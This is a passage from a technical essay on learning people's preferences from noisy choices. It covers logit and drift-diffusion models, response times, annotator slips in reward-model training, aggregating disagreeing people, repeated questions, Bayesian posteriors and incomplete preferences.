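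Overestimating precision did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the true utility function puts A above B by 1, a rival function puts B above A by 1, and the tenant picks B by mistake. The logit rule makes that choice exp(β) times as likely under the rival function as under the true one, which is 2.7 times when β = 1 and 148 times when β = 5. So a learner that assumes too high a precision can become almost certain of the wrong function after one mistake. If it assumes too low a precision and the tenant makes no mistakes, it still favours the right function but takes longer to become confident. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

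Precision also affects which kind of feedback is worth requesting. In their simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when precision was high and less informative when it was low, even when both had the same precision. A robot that overestimated a person's skill at demonstrating would keep asking for demonstrations and learn little from them.

### What response times add

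All of these estimates depend on an assumption about the noise. If a tenant picks A over B 60% of the time and the noise is symmetric, A has the higher utility. But the same choices could come from a tenant who slightly prefers A on 60% of occasions and very strongly prefers B on the other 40%, in which case B is better on average.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can separate them. People generally decide faster when one option seems much better than the other, so a fast choice indicates a large difference. The learner counts how often the tenant picked each flat within one second, within two seconds and so on. If A is ahead at every cut-off, then differences above any given size favour A at least as often as B. The average difference must therefore favour A, whatever the shape of the noise. In the lopsided example, B leads among the fast choices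 but A leads overall, so the learner draws no conclusion.

The standard noise models from economics and psychology all produce data that pass this test, so the test doesn't discard cases where those models are right. The 2018 version of *Time Will Tell* adds that if the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal preferences between options the person never compared. If the noise has the same distribution for every pair, response times can predict how often the person would choose each option.

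More detailed predictions come from the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe how people reach quick decisions. Evidence builds up over time with random fluctuations, and on average it moves towards the better option at a speed v equal to the utility gap. The person decides when the evidence reaches a threshold on either side. With both thresholds at distance 1 from the start and fluctuations of standard size, the model predicts

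P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2v)) and average time = tanh(v) / v

The first formula is the logit rule, so a learner that ignores response times can use the simpler logit model without losing anything. The second formula shows what information response times add.

| Utility gap v | 0 | 0.69 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better option | 50% | 80% | 98.2% | 99.97% |
| Average time | 1 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

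When the gap grows from 2 to 4, the choices hardly change but the average response time halves. Response times are most useful when one option is clearly better, because choices alone then provide the least information about the size of the gap. If the learner codes the two options as +1 and −1 and divides the average choice by the average time, the result is v. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* highlights this ratio.

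Researchers have begun to use these models in machine learning. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a version of the drift-diffusion model to fit a reward function to both choices and response times. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) obtains estimates that converge at a rate of 1/n, so ten times as much data cuts the error bound to a tenth. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats response times as a signal of how strongly annotators prefer one response to another, and cites evidence that annotators often answer faster when models trained on choices alone estimate a larger utility gap. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) extends the approach to annotators whose utilities differ.

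Response times are also noisy in ways the basic model leaves out. An annotator comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading, and an interruption such as a phone call can look like indecision. An extended version of the drift-diffusion model adds a separate period for taking in the options. Without a correction like this, a learner could infer that a choice was difficult when the text was just long.

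### Mislabelled comparisons in reward models

Developers of AI systems usually train reward models with the logit rule and a precision of 1. The training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded choice, so an annotator who clicks the wrong button on an easy comparison can have a large effect. If the model currently scores response A 5 units above response B, but the recorded choice is B, the penalty is 5.0. It falls by almost 1 for each unit by which training narrows the gap, which is close to the maximum rate for any comparison.

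Adding a slip rate weakens this pull. If p is the logit probability of the recorded choice and the annotator's answer is wrong with probability τ, the probability of the record becomes

(1 − τ)p + τ(1 − p)

With τ = 0.1, the penalty for the wrong click is about 2.2 and can't exceed 2.3, however large the gap grows. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so the mislabelled comparison has about a twentieth of its former influence. A close comparison keeps 80% of its influence. Lowering the precision would be cruder, because it weakens the evidence from every choice, including the correct ones.

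The slip rate also changes the estimated utilities. With a slip rate of 10%, the 8–2 and 7–3 splits in data set 1 imply utility gaps of 1.95 and 1.10, compared with 1.39 and 0.85 under the plain logit rule. The model then predicts that the tenant picks A over C 86% of the time, which is also compatible with nine out of ten, so thirty choices are not enough to tell which version is right.

If the assumed slip rate is too high, the learner dismisses surprising but correct answers, such as those of an annotator who has spotted an error that the reward model missed. Developers can estimate the rate from comparisons that have an obvious answer. If annotators get 3 of 100 such comparisons wrong, a slip rate of about 3% is a reasonable starting point. A repeat rate is less suitable because, besides slips, it counts reversals between nearly equal responses, which the logit rule already allows for.

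## Separating disagreement between people from error

The choice models above describe one person's choices, but developers of reward models usually pool choices from many people. Pooled choices can contradict each other even when each person ranks the options consistently and never makes a mistake.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the classic case in the eighteenth century. Here are three tenants with different rankings of the flats:

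| Tenant | Ranking | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A | B | C |

The majority picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, the same cycle as in data set 2. Each flat wins three of its six comparisons, so a single logit fit gives all three flats the same utility and predicts a 50% chance for each option in every comparison. The fit treats the choices of three tenants with firm preferences as those of one tenant with no preferences.

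It could avoid this mistake by recording who made each choice. Suppose many tenants compare each pair once and the majorities are again two to one. If the tenants hold the three rankings above, nobody's own answers form a cycle. If the tenants are instead all alike, and each has an independent two-thirds chance of siding with the majority on each pair, the pooled counts will be the same, but a third of the tenants will give cyclic answers.

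### Why a single function treats disagreement as noise

A learner that fits a single utility function to several people's choices has to treat every choice that contradicts the function as an error. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. The fitted function scores the two responses about equally, which suits neither user. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe such a function as belonging to a "mythical user".

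Pooled choices can also violate the logit rule even when every individual follows it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes this point about choice models in general. Suppose half the tenants value A 3 units above B and B 3 units above C, and the other half are indifferent among all three. With a precision of 1, A beats B in 73% of the pooled choices, and B beats C equally often. A logit fit to those two rates predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, but the actual rate is 75% because the indifferent tenants still choose at random. If a learner treated the choices as a single tenant's, A and C might wrongly appear unusually hard to compare.

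### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when people disagree, standard reward learning with the logit rule ranks options by their Borda count, given unlimited data and every pair compared equally often. An option's Borda count, a term from voting, is the average rate at which it wins against the others. The ranking follows because the best fit matches each option's predicted number of wins to its actual number. Raising an option's utility raises its predicted wins, so options that win more must get higher utilities.

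Their proofs include a case in which this ranking differs from the ranking by average utility. Applied to ten tenants who always pick the flat they like better, it looks like this:

| | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for six tenants | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for three tenants | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for one tenant | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 65% | 25% |

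Flat A has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the other flats. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 90% of those with C, which gives it the highest average win rate. The logit fit sets u(B) at 1.17, u(A) at 1.03 and u(C) at 0, so the learner recommends B.

This also gives people a reason to lie. If two of the six tenants who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate would fall to 55% and A would rank first.

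More data of the same kind can't fix the problem. Suppose everyone values flat A at 0. In one building, half the tenants value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Tenants in both buildings split evenly between A and B, so no method can determine from the choices which building they came from. The two rankings can agree, for instance when people's deviations from the average utility are independent across options and have the same well-behaved distribution for each.

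However, average utility isn't obviously the right target. Averaging requires a common scale for comparing different people's utilities, which choices alone don't provide. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that if a chatbot for college applicants doesn't follow average utility, it might stop mentioning grants for low-income students because most of its users are well off and prefer other content. They also warn that following average utility could let a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else.

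Gölz and colleagues measured how much average utility a learner can lose when everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and choices follow the logit rule. If each person makes only one comparison and the precision is 5, every method has some population for which it achieves at most about 39% of the best possible average. At high precision, the Borda count's worst case is at least about twice as bad as the corresponding limit for all methods.

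Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It looks for a mixture of options that wins at least half the time against any alternative. For the ten tenants it picks A, and for Condorcet's three it gives each flat a one-third chance. But it produces a policy for choosing, not a utility function.

### A separate function for each person

If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other, a system that always gives the first disappoints 49% of its users. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use this example to argue for fitting utilities to individuals. In their model, a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of features that everyone shares, with weights specific to that person. The program learns the features from many people's choices, so each choice needs an anonymous label for the person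 who made it. For a new person, the program has to learn only the weights.

The model was tested on simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length. Given ten choices from a new person, the model predicted about 70% of that person's other choices, and it adapted well with 30. But the simulated people never made errors, so the test doesn't show whether the model can distinguish differences in taste from errors.

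A hierarchical model deals with slips by splitting the weights into two parts:

weights for person i = average weights + personal deviation of person i

The learner penalises large deviations, so its estimates for people who have made few choices stay close to the average. Suppose the utility gap between A and B has a standard deviation of 1 across tenants. For a close pair and a precision of 1, a tenant's own n answers should get a weight of roughly n/(n + 4), and the average tenant's gap should get the rest. Four answers then get about half the weight. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, it takes about 16 answers to reach the same weight, because a surprising answer is then more likely to be an error.

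In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) tested shared features on 28 human volunteers. They learned each volunteer's weights from 15 choices, then offered them tailored responses alongside the default ones from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The volunteers preferred the tailored response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Some of that gain could come from tastes the volunteers had in common, since they did not compare responses tailored to different volunteers.

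Their method also needs several people to judge the same pairs, which few data sets provide. The PRISM data don't, so the researchers used language models as annotators for that test. In their simulations, training a separate model for each person took about 25 times as much data to perform as well as their method.

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) compares models fitted to different people's choices. With 100 choices from each simulated person, both members of all six pairs tested preferred their own model over the other member's. A small trial with humans showed the same pattern. In *P-GenRM* (2026), accuracy on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' responses, rose from 59.8% with one earlier choice per user to 72.7% with three, but a fourth did not raise it further.

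The strongest evidence against these methods comes from *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), which fitted a hierarchical model to PRISM and to Community Alignment, another collection of people's choices between responses. The Community Alignment sample had 200 people with a median of 225 choices each. The shared weights improved accuracy on new choices from 64% to 67%, but the personal deviations changed it by less than 0.1 percentage points and didn't help even for people with more than 200 choices. For new people, fitting deviations to five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

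A comparison with an earlier method, LoRe, shows how a model can fit errors as if they were tastes. LoRe matched 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but predicted only 61% of new ones. Its published results looked better, but a bug in the data preparation had affected them.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could find differences between people by adding known differences to data. On artificial data, a person's own weights beat another person's by 40 percentage points, and the method also recovered a preference they added to the PRISM data. The method would therefore probably have detected large differences of that form.

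But the planted preferences were directions in the features of an existing reward model, trained without distinguishing between people. Real differences between people might depend on things those features leave out. Barreto and colleagues found that adding personal weights to features learned this way gave no improvement, even though their simulated people disagreed strongly. The null result is therefore good evidence against adding personal weights to a standard reward model, but weaker evidence that people agree.

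### A few groups of people

A mixture model assumes that people fall into a small number of groups, each with its own utility function. The data don't show who belongs to which group, so researchers usually fit the model by expectation–maximisation. This algorithm starts with a guess at each group's utilities. It calculates how probable each person's choices would be under each group's utilities, and from that how likely the person is to belong to each group. It then refits every group's utilities, giving more weight to the people more likely to belong to it, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

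Separating disagreement from error works poorly if the learner can't link choices made by the same person. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that mixtures of logit models are not identifiable in general, but that a mixture of two is identifiable for almost all utilities if there are at least five options and people compare every pair. Counting the unknowns suggests why the number of options matters. With three flats, a two-group model has five unknowns (two utility gaps for each group, plus the share of people in one group), but the pooled data give only three win rates, one for each pair. With five flats, there are nine unknowns and ten win rates.

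*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more pessimistic result, that pairwise choices can't identify the distribution of preferences among annotators and that the learner needs rankings of three or more responses. The two results are compatible because assuming exactly two groups rules out most possible distributions. A ranking helps because it contains several choices by the same person. If each of Condorcet's tenants ranked all the flats, the rankings would reveal the three groups.

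Groups can also supplement personal data. When *P-GenRM* added 50 prototypes of typical users, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.5% on PRISM. The rise on Chatbot Arena, from 72.7% to 74.3%, was within the margin of error.

### A distribution of utilities for each option

When nobody has recorded who made which choice, the learner can still estimate how much an option's utility varies. In the simpler version of distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, each option has a mean utility μ and a standard deviation s, and

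P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

This resembles the probit model, except that the spread, s, can differ between options. A response that some people love and others hate gets a large s. The learner can calculate r², the share of all variation in utility that comes from differences between the options' means. The rest comes from factors missing from the data, such as who was choosing.

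They tested this on data in which some annotators had judged how helpful a chatbot's responses were and others how harmless. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they combined the two without labelling which was which, indicating that the method had detected the conflict. They then scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, to penalise responses that people might strongly dislike. With this scoring, the version that allows distributions of any shape preferred the harmful response for 13% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points.

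However, one person who answers erratically and two people who firmly disagree can produce the same large spread s, so s alone can't distinguish error from disagreement. The normal version also can't reproduce Condorcet's cycle, because it always predicts that the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time.

### Asking the same person twice

A single person usually makes too few choices for any of these remedies to separate disagreement from error. If nine tenants pick A over B and a tenth picks B, the tenth may have unusual tastes or may have misread the listing. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

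The reply is to repeat questions. In the theory that Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, apply to risky choices, a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block of questions, so a reversal within the block is an error. Between blocks, the true preferences may change. Suppose 100 tenants compare A with B twice:

| Tenants' preferences | Error rate | A twice | One of each | B twice |
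|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prefer A | 40% | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| 60% prefer A | 0% | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 62.5% prefer A | 10% | 51 | 18 | 31 |

In each row, 60% of all answers favour A, but the number of reversals differs. If the error rate is e and errors are independent, the share of tenants who reverse is 2e(1 − e), however many of them prefer A. The learner can therefore work out e from the reversals, and then use it to work out the share of tenants who prefer A.

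Two answers from each tenant are enough to separate error from disagreement in the group, but not always for an individual. In the last row, a tenant who picks A twice has a 99% probability of preferring A. For a tenant who picks A only once, the probability stays at 62.5%, as it was before they answered.

To rank options by average utility, the learner also has to know how strong people's preferences are. Suppose a fifth of tenants pick A over B 99% of the time and the rest do so 35% of the time. A wins only 48% of the pooled choices. But with a precision of 1, the utility gaps are 4.6 and −0.6, which average 0.4 in A's favour across all tenants.

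Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show how repeats recover this average. If a tenant picks A with probability p and B with probability q, the logit rule gives

u(A) − u(B) = (1/β) × [(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …]

The chance of picking A twice in a row is p², and the chance of picking it three times in a row is p³, so the learner can estimate each term from a few repeats. The terms shrink quickly unless p is close to 0 or 1. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed per person and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two options. One of their methods stops after a random number of repeats. In simulations with Δ between 0.06 and 0.002, it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons on average. The number of people needed grows much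 faster, roughly in proportion to 1/Δ². They assume that everyone has the same known precision. Without this assumption, the learner could mistake a careful person for one with strong preferences.

Repeats use up answers that could have come from other people. Barreto and colleagues derive an error bound for m people with n answers each, which depends mainly on

(variation within people / n + variation between people) / m

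For a fixed number of answers, this is smallest when every answer comes from a different person. Collecting one answer per person works well for estimating how well a given model predicts the population's choices, but it doesn't let a learner measure anyone's error rate. A compromise is to ask most people different questions and repeat a few questions for some of them.

The repeats also have to be independent, so researchers put other questions between them to keep people from copying their first answers. Error rates can differ between people who answer the same question, since some are closer to indifference than others. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that some annotators have no stable preference, so their apparent disagreement with others may disappear when they answer again in a later session.

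## Keeping a probability distribution over utility functions

Repeated questions and hierarchical models improve the learner's estimate, but a single best estimate doesn't show how many other utility functions fit the observed choices almost as well. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each candidate function, so it can take every plausible one into account when it makes a recommendation.

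### Updating on choices

The learner starts with a prior. After each choice, it multiplies a candidate's probability by the probability that the candidate gave to that choice, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(u given the choices) ∝ P(u) × P(the choices given u)

In data set 1, the tenant picked A over B eight times out of ten. Suppose the learner starts with four equally likely values for the utility gap between A and B, and uses the logit rule with a precision of 1.

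| Utility gap u(A) − u(B) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of picking A | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Probability of the ten choices | 0.000015 | 0.00098 | 0.0059 | 0.0051 |
| Posterior | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The average gap under the posterior is 1.34, and the learner expects the tenant to pick A next time with a probability of 78%.

A wrong answer lowers the probability of the true gap without excluding it. If the gap is really 2 and the tenant picks B on the first question, the probability of that gap falls from 25% to 7%, and later answers can raise it again. Each choice of A multiplies the odds of a gap of 1 against a gap of −1 by e, or about 2.7, and each choice of B divides them by e. Eight As and two Bs, in any order, give odds of e⁶, or about 400 to 1.

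This tolerance comes from the choice model rather than from Bayes' rule. If the model gives errors a probability of zero, one mistaken choice permanently rules out the true function, as in the constraint methods. A prior of zero also rules out a function permanently. The gap that best fits the 8–2 split, 1.39, is not among the four candidates, so its prior is zero. After 1,000 choices in the same proportion, a gap of 1 would be more than 800,000 times as probable as a gap of 2, and the learner would be almost certain of a wrong value. Most priors therefore cover a continuous range.

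### Priors for known and unknown shapes

The simplest priors assume a formula with a few unknowns, such as one number for risk aversion, or a weight for rent and another for distance from the centre. The learner puts a distribution, often a normal one, on each unknown. This works with little data, but the formula may be wrong. If the tenant likes a moderate distance best, no single weight on distance can express that, however many choices the learner has to work with.

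A Gaussian process is a prior for functions of unknown shape. It treats the utilities of any set of options as jointly normal, and a formula called a kernel sets how strongly they are correlated. With a common kernel, the covariance between flats at distances x and x′ from the centre is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

where s is the spread of the utilities and ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades. If ℓ is 2 km, flats whose distances differ by 1 km have a correlation of 0.88, and flats whose distances differ by 6 km have a correlation of about 0.01. The learner can therefore estimate the utility of a flat the tenant has never seen from choices about similar flats.

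Benavoli and Azzimonti favour Gaussian processes because they can fit a consistent person's choices exactly, don't require utility to be a weighted sum of features, and show how uncertain their estimates are. The basic method takes time proportional to the cube of the amount of data, although standard approximations make this roughly linear.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) illustrate the method with a hidden utility curve over options numbered from 1 to 9. After 30 error-free comparisons, the average curve under the posterior ranked the options in the same order as the hidden curve, although its shape was different.

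### Computing the posterior

A normal prior combined with the logit rule gives a posterior with no simple formula. With only one unknown, the learner can calculate the posterior at many closely spaced values. For the ten choices between A and B and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the most probable gap is 1.21 and the average is 1.33. The posterior is skewed to the right because the choices are stronger evidence against small gaps than against large ones.

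With many unknowns, the learner has to approximate the posterior. Laplace's method finds the posterior's peak and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature there. In this example, it gives a 4.3% probability that B is better than A, while the exact figure is 2.7%. Expectation propagation adjusts a normal distribution until its mean and spread match those of the posterior as closely as possible. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples rather than assuming a normal shape, but it becomes slow as the number of unknowns grows.

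### What more data can settle

More choices reduce the learner's uncertainty about the gap between A and B, but not the randomness in the tenant's own choices. With the same normal prior, the gap's standard deviation is about 0.7 after ten choices and 0.08 after 1,000 choices in the same proportion.

Some quantities stay uncertain because the data have no bearing on them. Suppose u(A) = 1, u(C) = 0, and every value of u(B) between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. A million error-free choices among the three flats can show that B ranks between A and C, but every value of u(B) is still equally likely. The posterior average of 0.5 comes entirely from the prior. A learner can detect this by changing the prior and checking whether the answer changes.

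Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it. What is identifiable depends on the kind of choice:

| Data | What unlimited data fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free choices between sure options | The ranking | The sizes of the gaps |
| Noisy choices between sure options, if the logit rule holds | The gaps in units of noise | Precision and the scale of utility separately |
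| Varied choices between lotteries | The ratios of the gaps | The zero and the unit |
| Decisions in one environment | A set of possible functions | Which of them is right |
| Decisions in several environments | Usually a smaller set | Sometimes still more than one function |

The last two rows draw on Lazzati and Metelli, who study people collecting rewards over several steps. In their model, a utility function of the total reward represents the person's attitude to risk. If the result of every action is certain, the plan with the largest total is best under any increasing utility function, so the person's behaviour gives no information about their attitude to risk.

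When outcomes are uncertain, a person's choices depend on the shape of their utility function. In the paper's example, a person chooses between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Many people would take the €50 if they had earned nothing so far, but would gamble if they already had €1,000. If the gamble's two outcomes are equally likely, the first choice shows that u(50) ≥ ½u(0) + ½u(150), and the second that ½u(1,000) + ½u(1,150) ≥ u(1,050). These inequalities apply to different parts of the utility curve, so both can hold. A learner that ignored the earlier earnings would treat the two choices as inconsistent and wrongly attribute the difference to noise.

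### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

Chance is just as informative in yes-or-no decisions that have a right answer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a patient who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a patient who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c). Since (1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c) exactly when q ≥ c, a doctor who minimizes expected loss treats every patient whose risk is at least c.

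The learner can therefore find c by looking for the risk at which the doctor starts to treat. If that is 15%, the doctor regards a missed heart attack as 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If tests were perfect, q would always be 0 or 1, and doctors with very different values of c would make the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in this case every estimation method has some value of c for which its estimate is off by, say, 0.2 at least half the time, no matter how many decisions it uses.

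Their main theorem requires enough cases close to the threshold. The probability that q falls within ε above c must be at least p·ε for some positive number p, and the same must hold below c. Any threshold that agrees with all of the doctor's decisions is then within ε of the true c, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of decisions m satisfies

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p·ε)

If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the learner needs 738. They also prove that no method can reduce the number of decisions needed to guarantee this precision by more than a constant factor.

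As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, the doctor is choosing between lotteries, and patients with different risks supply the different odds.

The doctor doesn't have to use all the information. If the doctor is known to look only at blood pressure and heart rate, the learner can apply the same formula to the risk given those two measurements. If it is unknown what the doctor ignores, the learner needs a further technical condition, and the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε², so ten times the precision takes about a hundred times as many decisions.

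The theorem assumes that the learner knows the true risk in every case and that the doctor never makes a mistake. If the doctor misreads even one chart, there may be no threshold consistent with all the decisions, but the logit rule can allow for such errors. The two expected costs differ by q − c, so the probability of treatment becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−β(q − c))), and the learner can keep a posterior over c. A doctor who overestimates every risk is a harder problem, because the decisions look like those of a doctor who is more afraid of missing a heart attack.

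### Acting on the posterior

The usual way to act on a posterior is to calculate each option's expected utility under every candidate function, average the results weighted by the candidates' probabilities, and pick the option with the highest average. Boutilier (2003) calls this average "expected expected utility".

Minimax regret doesn't require a probability distribution over utility functions. An option's regret under a utility function is the utility the person loses by getting that option instead of the best one available. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, recommend the option with the smallest maximum regret across all the utility functions still possible. They argue that users have neither the ability nor the patience to specify a whole utility function, and that a good decision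 often requires only a small part of it.

Minimax regret is less pessimistic than the worst-case rule. With u(B) between 0.5 and 1, the worst-case rule favored the lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C over getting B for certain. But choosing B can fall short of the better option by at most 0.1, while choosing the lottery can fall short by 0.4, so minimax regret favors B. Maximizing average utility also favors B if all values of u(B) in that range are equally likely.

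The two rules disagree in the next case. The learner believes that u(B) is 0.7 with probability 90% and 0.3 with probability 10%.

| Option | Utility if u(B) = 0.7 | Utility if u(B) = 0.3 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.3 |
| Lottery | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.1 |

Average utility favours flat B, and minimax regret favours the lottery because it ignores how unlikely the second column is.

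Minimax regret works well with a feasible set, where each answer rules out utility functions, but badly with a posterior from noisy choices, where no candidate's probability ever reaches zero. After the ten choices between A and B, a gap of −1 still has a probability of 0.001, so the largest regret from recommending A is 1, the same as before the tenant answered anything. The learner would have to discard improbable candidates first, and the recommendation could then depend on the probability cut-off.

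A program can also use a posterior to decide when to leave a choice to the person. Benavoli and colleagues study a program that can act, do nothing or defer. Suppose it could move the tenant from B to A, and the four utility gaps are equally likely. Moving the tenant gains 0.5 on average. Letting the tenant decide gains 0.56, because the tenant, despite sometimes erring, usually refuses a worse flat. After the ten choices in data set 1, moving the tenant gains 1.34 on average and deferring gains 1.11.

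A program that keeps only a point estimate does not have this reason to defer. If its estimate of the gap is 0.5, the tenant's predicted chance of accepting A is 62% and the expected gain is 0.31, so the program acts. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, and a program with a point estimate never deferred. Programs that kept a posterior made similar decisions to one another, whichever approximation they used.

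### Putting rival functions on one scale

Averaging candidate utility functions requires a common scale, just as averaging different people's utilities does. Multiplying one candidate by 10 gives it ten times the influence on the average, and Boutilier warns that decisions are sensitive to such changes of representation. Minimax regret has the same weakness because it compares losses under different functions.

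In the last table, both candidates set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. No such convention is natural when the candidates disagree about which flat is best. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the tenant cares only about a river view, which only A has, and a 40% chance that they care only about a short commute, which only B and C have. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* examines several ways to rescale such functions. Min-max sets the best option to 1 and the worst to 0, while mean-max sets the best to 1 and the average utility over the options to 0.

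| Rescaling | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean-max | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean-max after C leaves the market | 0.2 | −0.2 | |

Under mean-max, the learner recommends B or C while both are available, but switches to A if C disappears, even though C only duplicates B. Of the five methods in the essay, only min-max is unaffected by duplicates. But min-max depends on the worst option, even if that option is irrelevant in practice. A commenter on the essay suggests giving a dollar the same value under every candidate. This is reasonable for someone who pays rent, but it fails if money has almost no value under some candidates. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* proposes rescaling each function by how much utility would be lost under it if the decision were based on a randomly drawn candidate.

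The learner can also use the logit rule to set a scale. If it assumes the same precision under every candidate, it measures all the gaps in units of the tenant's noise. The average gap of 1.34 for data set 1 relies on this assumption, which choices alone can't confirm.

### Gaps in the person's own ranking

Using a posterior assumes that one of the candidate functions is right and that the learner doesn't yet know which. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a person can have several utility functions at once. A tenant might have one for location and one for rent, with no fixed rate of exchange between them. If A is better on location and C is better on rent, the tenant has no preference between them, so more data can't reveal one. Such preferences are incomplete, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's first condition.

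Suppose a survey makes the tenant choose anyway. In the model, the tenant gives location a weight w and rent a weight 1 − w, and w varies from one choice to the next around an average t, with standard deviation τ. If A leads C by D₁ on location and by D₂ on rent (a negative number if C is cheaper), the tenant picks A when wD₁ + (1 − w)D₂ is positive. When w varies only a little, this gives approximately

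P(A over C) = Φ((tD₁ + (1 − t)D₂) / (τ|D₁ − D₂|))

With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, leads of 3 and −2 average 0.5, and the tenant picks A 84% of the time. If both leads are 0.5, the average is the same, but the tenant always picks A. So a tenant who makes no mistakes can look noisy, but only when the flats involve a trade-off.

As Benavoli and colleagues note, this formula is a probit model in which the noise depends on the question. We therefore can't use forced choices to distinguish this model from one in which the tenant has a single utility function but finds trade-offs hard to judge. The model also can't explain the cycle in data set 2, because in the model the tenant's majority choices follow the average weights, which put the three flats in a consistent order.

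Better evidence comes from experiments that let people decline to choose. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) found that about 40% of subjects expressed incomplete preferences between gambles, though they did so rarely, and that forcing them to choose produced more inconsistencies and reversals. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), most subjects who deferred some choices departed from utility maximisation mainly because of the deferrals, and incomplete preferences explained most of these subjects' behaviour better than a full ranking did.

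Declining to choose can have other causes. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people pick as many goods as they liked from each of 50 menus. Most people's choices were close to maximising a utility function, typically with more than three ties between goods, so some apparent gaps in preferences may be indifference. Other gaps may disappear as people think about their options. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* reports some evidence that people who had to choose learned their own preferences during the experiment, without any new information.

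Small improvements can help to separate these explanations. Suppose the tenant can't choose between A and C, and A's landlord makes a small rent cut that the tenant clearly values. An indifferent tenant now picks A. A tenant who can't detect small differences in utility might still hesitate, but only if C was slightly ahead before the cut. Now suppose A returns to its old rent and C gets a small cut that the tenant also clearly values. If the tenant hesitates again, A must have been slightly ahead, which contradicts the first result. A single utility function with a fixed threshold therefore can't explain a tenant who hesitates both times. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) reports that about half its subjects fitted a model of incomplete preferences, and that neither mistakes nor a threshold of this kind could account for the pattern.

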